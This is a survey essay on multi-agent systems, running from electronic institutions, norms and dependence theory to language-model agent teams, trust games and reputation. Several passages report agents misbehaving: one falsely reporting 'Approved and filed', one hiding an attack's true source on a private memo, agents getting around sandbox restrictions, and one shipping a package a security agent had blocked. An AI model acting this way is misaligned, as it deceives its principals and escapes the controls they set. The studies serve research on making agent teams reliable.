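In one run, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The bid broke a condition of the auction, so the scene manager rejected it.

Like the social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz, this control makes some violations impossible. But a social law is part of the agent's own program, whereas AMELI puts the restriction in the software around the agent, so an owner gains nothing by rewriting the agent to ignore the rule.

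AMELI can block a message but cannot force an agent to send one. If a buyer never pays, the debt stays on its governor's list, and Esteva and colleagues describe no penalty. Similarly, a governor could stop B from reserving the slot for a third day but could not make B run the analysis.

### Rules that agents can break

Jones and Sergot used the word "regimentation" for mechanisms that force agents to comply. Artikis and Sergot object that regimentation is not always practical and that it makes a system rigid, which may discourage agents from joining. The enforcing device can also fail. They conclude that an institution needs rules for what happens after a violation.

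They wrote such rules in the event calculus for NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. The event calculus is a logic in which a fact holds from the event that starts it until an event that ends it. Given a list of events, a program computes what each agent has the power, permission or obligation to do at any given time.

In their example run, agent ag3 accepts a quote of 23 for a book that it cannot afford. The rules forbid this, but ag3 has the power to accept, so its acceptance still creates a contract. It pays only 13, and at the deadline it loses its role as a consumer because it has broken two rules. If it had broken only the rule on payment, it would have been suspended for 10 time steps. In the same run, another consumer accepts a quote 14 steps after a merchant issued it. Quotes last 10 steps, so this acceptance creates no contract and brings no penalty.

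Penalties need careful design. A fine has no effect on a merchant with no money, so Artikis and Sergot added a rule that suspends any merchant after 100 unsolicited quotes to one consumer. A consumer with many unpaid contracts might prefer the harsher penalty of expulsion, because losing the role also removes the obligations that came with it, while a suspended consumer keeps its debts. The institution would have to collect the debts before expelling the consumer to avoid this.

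Several models of organisations also leave agents free to disobey:

- **MOISE+**, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, has three parts. The first describes roles and groups, the second breaks the organisation's goals into sets called missions, and the third links the two by stating which roles may or must take on which missions.
- **OperA**, from Virginia Dignum's 2004 thesis, also lets the agents fill in details. An agent that takes a role signs a contract stating how it will perform it, and agents make further contracts about how they will interact.
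- **JaCaMo**, a programming platform from the early 2010s, combines a language for belief-desire-intention agents, a shared environment of software tools, and organisations in the style of MOISE+. The tools can detect that an agent has not met an obligation, and other agents can then decide on a sanction.

For the group's analysis, a MOISE+ designer could define an "analyst" role and oblige its holder to take on a mission that includes running the analysis. B could take the role and still refuse the mission because its own paper was urgent. The group would then know which duty B had neglected, but would need a sanction or another analyst to get the work done. AMELI's method is better for acts that pass through the institution's software, such as reservations. For work done elsewhere, the institution can only monitor agents and sanction them.

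### Deciding whether to join

Since an institution restricts its members, an agent needs a reason to enter one. Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason…*, extended dependence theory to this decision. In their definition, an agent has full power over a task if it meets four conditions:

Full power = ability + permission + awareness of both + freedom to commit to the task

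If A puts its editing at a coordinator's disposal, A can still edit but no longer decides when, so it loses its full power to edit and the coordinator gains indirect power to edit.

Because permission is part of power, an agent can depend on another for permission alone. A depends on the booker for the slot even if A knows how to use the computer. The published formula for this mistakenly says that *if* A lacks permission, *then* the other agent can grant it. It should say that A lacks permission *and* the other agent can grant it. Read literally, the published version would make an agent that already has permission depend on everybody.

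Within a group, one agent can have power over another through its role, a norm or a contract, as well as through dependence. Authority covers only certain tasks. In the paper's football example, a coach can tell a player which move to make but not which foot to use. When the power comes from a norm, it belongs to the group, and an agent that enforces the norm acts as the group's representative.

A can use these definitions to compare its position outside and inside a group with B and C:

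| | Outside the group | Inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| C's help with the analysis | C has no reason to give it | A coordinator with authority over C can assign it |
| The computing slot | A bargains for it each time | A has a right to it on certain days |
| A's editing | A chooses whose papers to edit | The coordinator can assign A's editing |
| B's promises | B keeps them only while it needs A | The group's rules require B to keep them |

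Carabelea and colleagues think the main reason to join is security, the last of these gains. A gives up the chance to cheat, but so do the others.

C would gain less by joining, because it needs nothing from A or B but would still give up time and control. The group would have to offer it something, such as extra slots. C can still refuse to help A, but it now does so when deciding whether to join rather than at each request.

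The theory lists gains and losses without a way to weigh them. Pereira, Prada and Santos (2013), in *Bases of Social Power for Agents*, proposed a formula for a related decision, whether to do what another agent wants:

Total force = change in own utility + sum of (probability × magnitude) for each source of power

The sources of power, which include rewards, coercion, expertise and legitimate authority, come from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. The agent complies if the total is above 0. Suppose C, now a member, would lose 3 by running A's analysis. The coordinator's authority has a probability of 0.9 and a magnitude of 2, and a promised reward has a probability of 0.5 and a magnitude of 4. The total is −3 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) = 0.8, so C complies. Without the reward, the total would be −1.2 and C would refuse. Someone has to supply these numbers, and the result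 depends entirely on them.

Neither paper reports an experiment. Carabelea and colleagues had started to write their reasoning mechanism in the programming language Prolog, and Pereira and colleagues offered a conceptual framework.

### Use in practice and the cost of writing rules

The clearest case of practical use is a hotel information system based on ideas from electronic institutions, which by 2006 was running in 10 hotels with 2,040 rooms. Its agents connected users to business rules and databases. The system is evidence that electronic institutions can organise a company's work, but not that they can control agents from competing owners, which was their original purpose. Another team applied the approach to outpatient care in a hospital.

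Most other evidence consists of demonstrations. The NetBill run shows that the rules produce the intended powers and penalties, and the auction shows that AMELI blocks an invalid bid. Neither measures whether agents achieve more with an institution than without one.

Writing the rules takes a lot of work. Artikis and Sergot needed more than two dozen for a simplified NetBill that left out the bank transfers and most actions of the server that handles payment. The rules were also fixed before the system started, so members could not change, for example, the permitted ratio of consumers to merchants. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, recognised the need for methods and tools to ease development. An editor such as ISLANDER saves programming, but the designer still must decide what every role may do at every step.

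Commitments had similar difficulties. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, earlier theories were cumbersome in practice because they lacked variables, which made it hard to handle many merchants, goods and prices. Their version adds variables and covers payment by instalments, combined orders and refunds. By 2013, after more than a decade of research, commitments were still little used outside research.

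Other critics thought the computer models were too simple. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticised a model that lists which agents can exercise a power but does not define what exercising it means. They recommended analysing each concept fully before simplifying it, so that designers know what they have left out. The advice is sound for a court or a large market, but it adds to the work that already put people off. The extra work is easiest to justify when many agents repeat the same kind of transaction. Three agents that share a computer for a week would probably do better with a simple rota.

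### Common records, reliable enforcers and members with something to lose

Institutions require acts that software can recognise. AMELI compares each message with a fixed pattern, so a sensible offer fails if its form is unexpected. Commitments likewise need conditions that someone can observe. The arrival of an analysis is easy to record, but judging whether B used the right statistical test may take an expert.

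The enforcing software must also be reliable, and agents must be unable to bypass it. If A and C can agree privately to swap slots, the governors' records no longer show who is using the computer. Artikis and Sergot assumed that the server handling payments always fulfils its obligations. If the booker or the server is corrupt, the institution needs another agent with the power to remove it.

Finally, sanctions have to matter to the agent or its owner. A ban works only if the agent cannot return under a new name, a problem reputation systems also faced. NetBill offers some protection by requiring consumers to have a balance of at least 1,000 to apply. However, the agent keeps this money, so a rich owner could enter as often as it liked.

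## Dependence and authority in groups of language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

The institutions of the 1990s and 2000s had to give agents with different owners a reason to join and obey. Most language-model groups that researchers have studied have a single owner, who starts them for a particular job and writes their roles and rules. In this respect they are closer to Smith's Contract Net than to the open systems that followed it.

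### Orchestrators and workers

The workers under an orchestrator often run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. One might be prompted to write code and another to look for bugs. Companies were using such designs in production by 2025, according to Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026).

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a larger group with three roles. Planners study the program, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finishes its task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of a cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. In close to a week, such a group wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor's *agent swarm model economics* compares this kind of structure to the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of firms. The effort of coordinating grows faster than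 the work, so organisations form tiers of small units instead of having everyone talk to everyone.

### A dependence network that the owner fixes

Suppose one owner rebuilds the earlier group from language models. An orchestrator, O, must deliver the report. A writes the text, B runs the analysis, and C checks the figures against a customer database. All four use the same model, but each works in its own sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. Only B's sandbox has the statistics software, and only C has the database password. A, B and C can exchange messages only through O.

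| Who depends | On whom | For what | What creates the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | B | The analysis | Only B has the software |
| O | C | The check | Only C has the password |
| O | A | The text | A's prompt calls it the writer |
| A | B | The figures | Only B has the software |
| A, B and C | O | Tasks and each other's results | All messages pass through O |

The owner created every link, either by an access setting or by a prompt. The two kinds differ in strength. O cannot run the analysis without B, but it could write the text itself, since it uses the same model as A. O therefore does not depend on A under Sichman and Demazeau's definition, but only in the wider sense that delegating the text saves time.

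The owner has also fixed the agents' goals. B has no paper of its own for A to edit, so B has nothing to ask for in return, and each worker adopts whatever goal O sends it. The benevolence assumption holds again because one designer can write benevolence into every agent.

The owner leaves open whether O will notice that it needs C, what exactly O will ask for, and whether B will judge correctly that it can run the analysis. A theory of dependence could still be useful for these questions.

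### Two critiques from classical researchers

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argued that many of these groups lack basic features of multi-agent systems. One of the co-authors is Michael Wooldridge, who had helped to define the weak and strong notions of an agent thirty years earlier. They made four criticisms:

1. **Social behaviour.** Developers train language models in isolation to answer users, rather than to deal with other agents. An orchestrator or a script then makes the models cooperate, and some groups amount to a majority vote among copies.
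2. **Environment.** Designers assume that every participant is a language model that reads text. Such a model can act differently in identical situations, and may not keep a consistent picture of its surroundings.
3. **Coordination and communication.** Agents mostly take turns or work side by side, while real concurrent systems must handle messages that arrive at any moment. Ordinary language is also expensive and ambiguous compared with the structured languages of the 1990s.
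4. **Emergence.** Researchers report surprising group behaviour without defining or measuring it.

The evidence for these points is uneven. For the second, La Malfa and colleagues coded the environments in about 110 benchmark and evaluation papers from 2023 to April 2025. Most were deterministic and showed each agent only part of the situation, and the vast majority used text. For the third, they found only 22 works that modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, in a field where one list of papers has more than 1,400 entries. For the fourth, they examined more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour and found clear metrics in only a few. They made no such count for the first point, which rests on other researchers' studies, many from 2023. The coding describes the environments researchers built, so it cannot show that the agents lack social ability.

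La Malfa and colleagues also present objections to their position. Several companies treat agents as components that an orchestrator manages, and many practical tasks don't need an open environment. These objections are serious for a group of agents with one owner and one goal.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compared current systems with ten classical concepts. They judged six to be missing or hardly used, including explicit beliefs and goals, negotiation, norms and roles, and trust. They rated the other four as weak: communication protocols, joint planning, strategic reasoning, and models of what other agents believe.

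They illustrated the communication problem with the example of someone who wants to avoid a guest and has his personal agent ask the host's agent when the guest will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent can look up the time. A classical agent language has separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". A language model acting as the host's agent might contact the guest to ask, and mention the request as the reason.

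The ten ratings are the judgement of two experts and are not based on a count of systems. They also concern explicit components, so "missing" does not mean that the behaviour never occurs. For example, a language model can bargain in words even if its program has no negotiation module. Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a classical agent and letting a language model handle the practical details of complex actions. The classical part can then check whether the action had the intended result.

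### The failure study by Cemri and colleagues

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues looked at what goes wrong in practice. Their data, as Meiklejohn summarises them, are more than 1,600 annotated traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven software frameworks. They also built and validated a language-model judge that could label traces on a large scale. They distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines as follows:

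| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| System design | Agents violate their task or role, or the group has no rule for when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents restart a conversation, drift off the task or ignore each other's input |
| Task verification | Agents do not check the result, or check it incorrectly |

According to La Malfa and colleagues, inter-agent misalignment accounted for 37% of the failures. This percentage does not measure how often a group fails.

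Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of sophisticated people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. If they are right, a group's structure should help to predict its failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tentatively supports this with a few case studies of groups that estimate probabilities. In a group whose members criticised one another, the correct minority view disappeared. In a chain of agents, later ones committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

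Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger experiment that varied both the model and how the agents were organised. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another prescribed the types of team, such as programmers and play testers. A third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

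The choice of model made more difference. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, wrote changes that often conflicted, and then abandoned many of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted into the shared program, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

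Newer models coordinated better under the same prompts, which counts to some extent against Cemri and colleagues' conclusion. The results are a weaker test of organisation, because the experiment changed only what the prompts told the agents. An agent that is chief executive only in a prompt cannot stop another agent from doing something else.

### Large teams in 2026

Other groups completed very large projects in the same year. In August, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Martin and colleagues report that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The solution was a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could search the graph for pieces that were ready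 to work on.

Martin and colleagues then tried a much simpler arrangement with 1,000 agents. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, along with 47 lemmas from the first project, a shared database and general programming tools. They named one agent the lead and told it to divide the work among the other 999. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. No researcher steered the run, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first project, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

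People directed the third project more closely. Over 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math guided dozens of agents in formalising the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). The agents started from a blueprint that the staff gave them and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the blueprint as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

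### Why the proof teams needed so little social reasoning

The set-up that Martin and colleagues describe has nothing like Sichman and Demazeau's external descriptions, which include entries for what each agent can do. Dependence theory starts from differences in ability, but all 1,000 agents ran on the same model with the same tools, so their entries would have been almost identical. For any piece of work, the lead had an OR-dependence on 999 interchangeable helpers, meaning that any one of them could do it, so no single helper had much power over the lead.

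The important dependence was between statements, because a theorem's proof is incomplete until its lemmas are proved. A graph or a database can record these dependencies without representing any agent's goals. Lean also removed most of the need for agents to judge one another, because it rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Dignum and Dignum recommend a similar division of labour, in which a language model does the work and a conventional program checks the result.

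The two Fermat projects do not show how much the hierarchy contributed. Martin and colleagues report no run without a lead, and the second team had a newer model as well as lemmas and milestones from the first. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because the goal is exact, the work divides into parts, and a computer can check the result. The groups that built fantasy games had no exact goal and no such check, though their work may have divided into parts.

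Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents in the first Fermat project did some checking of their own. They usually tested whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and so caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The second agent reviewed its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical.

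The agents might also have saved effort if they had known more about one another's work. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files were exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

Another experiment in Anthropic's study of multiagent systems roughly measured what coordination adds. Forty-five agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and found 266. Agents working independently found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and searched only the core parts of each project. Within those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of computation. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, because the agents with a forum chose where to search, built their own tools and specialised.

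### What agents know about their own abilities

Dependence theory applies more directly when agents have different tools and information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of such groups in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own documents, tools and passwords, and none could finish the task alone. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Other agents did much of the labelling, with human checks. The paper's claims are about which failures occur, not how often.

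In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages by typing commands. The other agents accepted its report, and the group stopped trying.

This breaks Sichman and Demazeau's principle of self-knowledge in the way that is hardest to detect, because all the agents came to share the same false description. Their rule of preferring what an agent says about itself would have made the problem worse. A small test, such as asking the agent to fetch one page by any means, would have exposed the mistake.

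Agents also err in the opposite direction. La Malfa and colleagues mention MetaAgents, a system from 2023 whose agents imagined competence they did not have. The problem persisted with newer models in the 2026 runs, where a specialist in a contract negotiation reported "Approved and filed" but its lead found no record of an approval.

Estimates of effort are unreliable too. On the fifth morning of the first Fermat project, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of an important argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Another agent had estimated a few days for a lemma that needed a theorem the project expected to take months. A lead agent that assigned work by such estimates would avoid easy tasks and underestimate hard ones.

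An agent may also fail to recognise that the group depends on what it knows. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. Groups using the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to pool what they knew. Members either kept the decisive facts to themselves or did not press them against an apparent consensus.

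### False reports and hidden plans

A false report breaks the sincerity principle only if the agent knows it is false. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe final documents that listed files as "not provided" although another agent in the directory held them and nobody had asked it for them. An outside observer would need the records of what each agent had done to tell this mistake from a lie.

Agents made some false reports because they were instructed to. In the security scenarios, an agent had a private memo with instructions to hide the true source of an attack. It received proof of the source, along with a decoy address, and reported the decoy. Here the agent's sincerity depended on what its principal wanted, so training the model to be honest in general may not prevent such reports.

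The first Fermat project gives an example of careful reporting. When a member of staff asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, an agent replied that the platform had accepted it but an independent check was still to come. The agent had not been told to mislead anyone, and it shared the project's goal.

A belief-desire-intention program stores its goals and plans as entries, so they are easy to read. A language-model agent's owner can read the goal in its prompt, but an agent with a different owner cannot. DEPINT solved this problem by having agents announce their plans when they joined. Language-model agents can similarly write their plans in a shared file, as the Fermat agents did, and an owner may also be able to read the text a model produces while it reasons. Such text is useful evidence of what an agent is about to do. But a classical program selects its next action from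 the stored plan by a known rule, and no comparable rule makes a language model follow the plan it has written.

### When agents ask for help

The most direct test of dependence reasoning is whether an agent asks for what it lacks. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave lead agents legal work that required documents held by specialist agents. Every lead could consult a directory of the other agents. Leads contacted the specialist when the task named it as the holder of a missing document, but otherwise they often contacted no one and wrote the report from the files they had. One lead explained that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable".

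Sichman and Demazeau's mechanism would have found this need by comparing the documents in the plan with the entries for each agent. The models had similar information but generally did not make the comparison unless the wording of the task pointed to it. This is good evidence that an explicit dependence calculation would help groups whose members hold different resources.

Leads that sent requests did not always succeed. Some asked about files that only they had, and others submitted the final report before the replies arrived, which happened more often in larger groups. In some scenarios, adding new specialists disrupted arrangements that had worked before. Agents also changed limits when they passed a task on. An agent could leave a price ceiling or a required approval out of the instructions, and the next agent then did something its principal had not authorised.

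### Deference and the power to stop a colleague

Language-model agents can readily accept a leader. In a log in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a group of models from several companies briefed an agent called Fine-Tuned Leader and asked it to lead. The leader announced a software project and assigned each model a module, and the program was working within forty minutes. This was one harmless task, so it does not show whether the group would have refused a bad order.

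It is harder to give one agent the authority to limit another. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent sent the message BLOCK because a software package was malicious, but the agent responsible for the release shipped the package anyway. Although the security agent was free to send the message, it lacked what Jones and Sergot call institutional power, because no rule in the software made the message count as stopping the release.

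The owner could give the security agent that power by making the release program wait for its approval. Wording the prompt more strongly would be less certain to work, because the agent that had already ignored the warning would still make the decision.

A lead's authority can also distort measurements of the group. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the lead, the scores for the final documents changed significantly, while replacing the specialists produced gains and losses that roughly balanced. This does not establish that leadership matters most, because the lead writes the document and longer documents scored higher whatever the specialists did. For the same reason, a good score does not prove that the lead used its colleagues well.

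### Computing dependence from permissions and declared skills

An owner can compute part of the dependence network without reading any agent's mind. For the group of O, A, B and C, the calculation would run as follows:

1. **List what the task needs.** The report requires text, an analysis and a check against the customer database.
2. **Compare these needs with the access settings.** The settings show that only B has the statistics software and only C has the password. O therefore depends on both.
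3. **Test the skills that settings do not determine.** B has the software but may choose the wrong statistical method. Its description in the directory is a starting point, and a sample problem with a known answer gives better evidence.
4. **Pass the result to the orchestrator.** The software can add "C holds the database password" to O's task, or send C the request itself.

The fourth step uses the main finding about legal work, which is that lead agents ask when the task tells them who holds what. The second step also has some support. In scenarios where only one agent could browse the web or change a company database, success depended on whether that agent was present and whether another agent asked for its help.

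There were two exceptions. A capable group failed when the agent with access did not realise it had access. In other runs, agents without access succeeded by getting around their restrictions. Access settings show which agents depend on others only if the sandbox enforces them, because an agent that can reach the web by another route does not need the agent with the browser.

Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend that messages between agents have separate fields for capabilities, for the origin of information and for what the receiver may disclose. They also cite a 2025 position paper in which South and others argue that agents need authenticated delegation, which would let an agent verify that an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. A message with separate fields could include a price ceiling as a fixed field, and the payment program could reject any purchase above it, much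 as AMELI's governors blocked invalid bids.

If B and C belong to other owners, O's owner cannot see their access settings, so the second step is impossible. The directory then lists only what each owner chooses to advertise, and O must decide how much to trust it.

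## Trust and reputation between language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

An orchestrator that knows another owner's agent only from a directory entry must decide how much of the entry to believe. It could form beliefs about the agent's ability and motives, as Castelfranchi and Falcone proposed, or compute a score from the agent's record. Both methods require a model that can reason about trust and acts on its reasoning. Scoring also requires that an agent's past conduct predict its future conduct.

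### Reasoning about trust in a conversation

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and asked them to apply it to people. The models read five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student, who starts well, misses two deadlines without asking for help, and then leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, the model had to state both people's goals, assess the trust between them in terms of willingness, competence and safety, and suggest how to improve it. In a second part, the model played a supervisor or a student and planned how to win the other's trust.

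Debnath and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched the first author's own. For the first conversation, all four models scored 3 for identifying the goals, and GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness. After the missed deadlines, every model except Mixtral scored 3 for recognising that trust was now low, but they scored lower on the reasons for it. GPT-4o scored 1 on safety, and Llama scored 1 on both willingness and competence. GPT-4o also credited the professor with advice about methodology that he had never given.

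This evidence is thin because it rests on one person's answers, and the published scores cover only two of the five conversations and one of the two role-plays. The models also had the theory in their prompt, so the study tested whether they could apply a definition, not whether they would consider willingness and competence without being given the theory.

### Trust games

Trusting behaviour is usually tested with the trust game from economics. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In 2024 Xie and colleagues had models play the first player as 53 invented people. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), they concluded from the amounts sent and the models' written reasoning that the models generally showed trust. *The AI in the Mirror* objects that such reasoning is often a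 poor guide to why a model made its decision.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, compared three measures of one agent's trust in another. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model playing both agents. To build trust, they let the agents chat for three turns each, supplied a ready-made friendly conversation, or told the trusting agent in its prompt that the two were old partners. They then measured trust in one of these ways:

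- a questionnaire of 18 questions, originally written for human couples
- 36 versions of an investment game, with budgets of up to $100,000
- attempts to change the agent's answer to 434 disputed questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians.

Every way of building trust made the agents significantly easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. The other measures did not show the same pattern. Combining a chat with a trusting prompt increased persuasion the most and investment the least, and DeepSeek invested less after friendly conversations when the stakes were high. Across all variants, the correlations between persuasion, investment and self-reported trust ranged from low to strongly negative. An owner therefore cannot tell how easily an agent will believe a partner by asking the agent how much it trusts that partner.

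*Social Priors* (2026) found a similar gap between expectations and actions. Given $10, the model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after training meant to make it more prosocial, and $1.10 after antisocial training. When asked separately what it would get back if it sent all $10, the prosocial version predicted $12.60 and the antisocial version $13.20. Both versions predicted a profit, but the one that predicted more sent less. The amount sent probably reflects generosity as well as trust, so a trust game alone cannot separate the two.

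### Choosing how far to rely on a partner

Trust games have no correct amount to send, but Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios with correct answers. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or take over. The scenario states the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the correct action, which is the one with the lowest expected cost over the remaining decisions.

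They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. In most pairs, the model should make a different choice for each history. They used a further calculation to pick out 15 scenarios in which the best first step costs slightly more but reveals how reliable a partner is.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Optimal in both histories of a pair | Paid to learn about the partner |
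|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 100.0% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 97.2% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 94.4% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 80.6% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 86.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 80.6% | 3 of 15 |

The weaker models usually responded to the evidence but chose poorly. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs of histories, but picked the best action for both histories in only 86% of them. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to payment by results after it failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose payment by results after a success and a fully guaranteed contract after a failure, so they paid for too much protection both times.

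The models also tested partners too often. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, Sonnet bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it. Castelfranchi and Falcone had advised agents to stop investigating when a test costs more than it is expected to save.

For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied, as a good reputation system would. This corrected six of Haiku's eight errors but led to five new ones, and corrected four of Luna's six but led to three new ones, so each model made only one fewer error overall. An accurate score does not much help a model that cannot use it correctly. Sol's results show that the best models can use these probabilities when the rules are explicit, but agents outside the benchmark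 seldom know a partner's probabilities in advance.

### Believing a peer too readily

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and accept a peer's claims without checking them. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), two small models answered mathematics problems after seeing the answers of two peers. Qwen 2.5 3B got 73.0% right under ordinary conditions but 5.4% when both peers were wrong. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 43.2% to 13.5%.

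Liu tested a much stronger model on 53 questions in 1,908 trials. The model adopted a wrong claim 54.2% of the time when it received the claim before forming its own answer and could not check it. This fell to 31.6% when the model committed to an answer first, and to 4.2% when it could check the claim fully. Liu calls the results exploratory because a planned check on how the model used its tools failed. Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the drop from 54.2% to 31.6%. Being able to check made such a large difference that an owner would probably gain more by giving an agent the means to verify claims than by telling it to be sceptical.

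### Agents that rate each other

Other researchers have let language-model agents build reputations themselves. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) presents RepuNet, in which each agent forms an opinion of a partner after their first encounter and updates it when they meet again. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with a partner may gossip about that partner, so a listener can form an opinion of an agent it has never met. Agents use these opinions to choose partners and avoid those that take without giving. Each agent also keeps a record of its own reputation, which is meant to encourage good behaviour.

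*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) argues that RepuNet does not show that reputation can sustain cooperation among selfish agents, because RepuNet's designers planted some altruistic agents in the population. The paper makes a similar point about Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiments, in which cooperation emerged over generations of agents but depended on favourable starting conditions. In the paper's own system, selfish agents write judgements of each other in ordinary language instead of giving a numerical score, so they can explain why an agent refused to help.

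*CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation, with less encouraging results. Giving agents information about a stranger's past conduct worked significantly less well than having the same two agents meet repeatedly, and more detailed information made cooperation slightly worse. The models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Any reputation system depends on the reverse, so these models were apparently not using the records as the designers intended.

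### One name, another model

A record also has to describe the agent that will do the next job. Reputation models assume that an agent keeps its identity and changes slowly, but the owner of a language-model agent can replace its model overnight and keep its name, memory and directory entry. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) discusses whether the agent has then "migrated" or died, and whether two copies of one memory are both the original. It places identity in the lasting memory and code rather than in the model. This definition suits a user who wants an assistant to remember an unfinished task, but it is less useful to agent A, which has to predict whether B will still run analyses correctly.

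An agent may behave differently after its model is replaced, even if it keeps its memory. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) cites an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which agents kept their notes when their model was replaced. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

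Some habits survive a change of model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that when the larger model Qwen3.5-27B inherited a history from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it checked its work less, almost as little as the smaller model did. A's old evidence about B may therefore still be somewhat useful after B's model is replaced, but A cannot tell how useful.

Suppose B has its earlier record of eight good analyses and two bad ones, which gives it a beta score of 0.75. Its owner then installs a cheaper model that gets only 40% of analyses right, and tells nobody. If exactly 40% of the new jobs go well, A's score for B changes as follows:

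| | A keeps the old record | A keeps it with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | A starts a new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the swap | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After 10 more jobs | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Jobs until the score reaches 0.45 | 72 | 22 | 2 |

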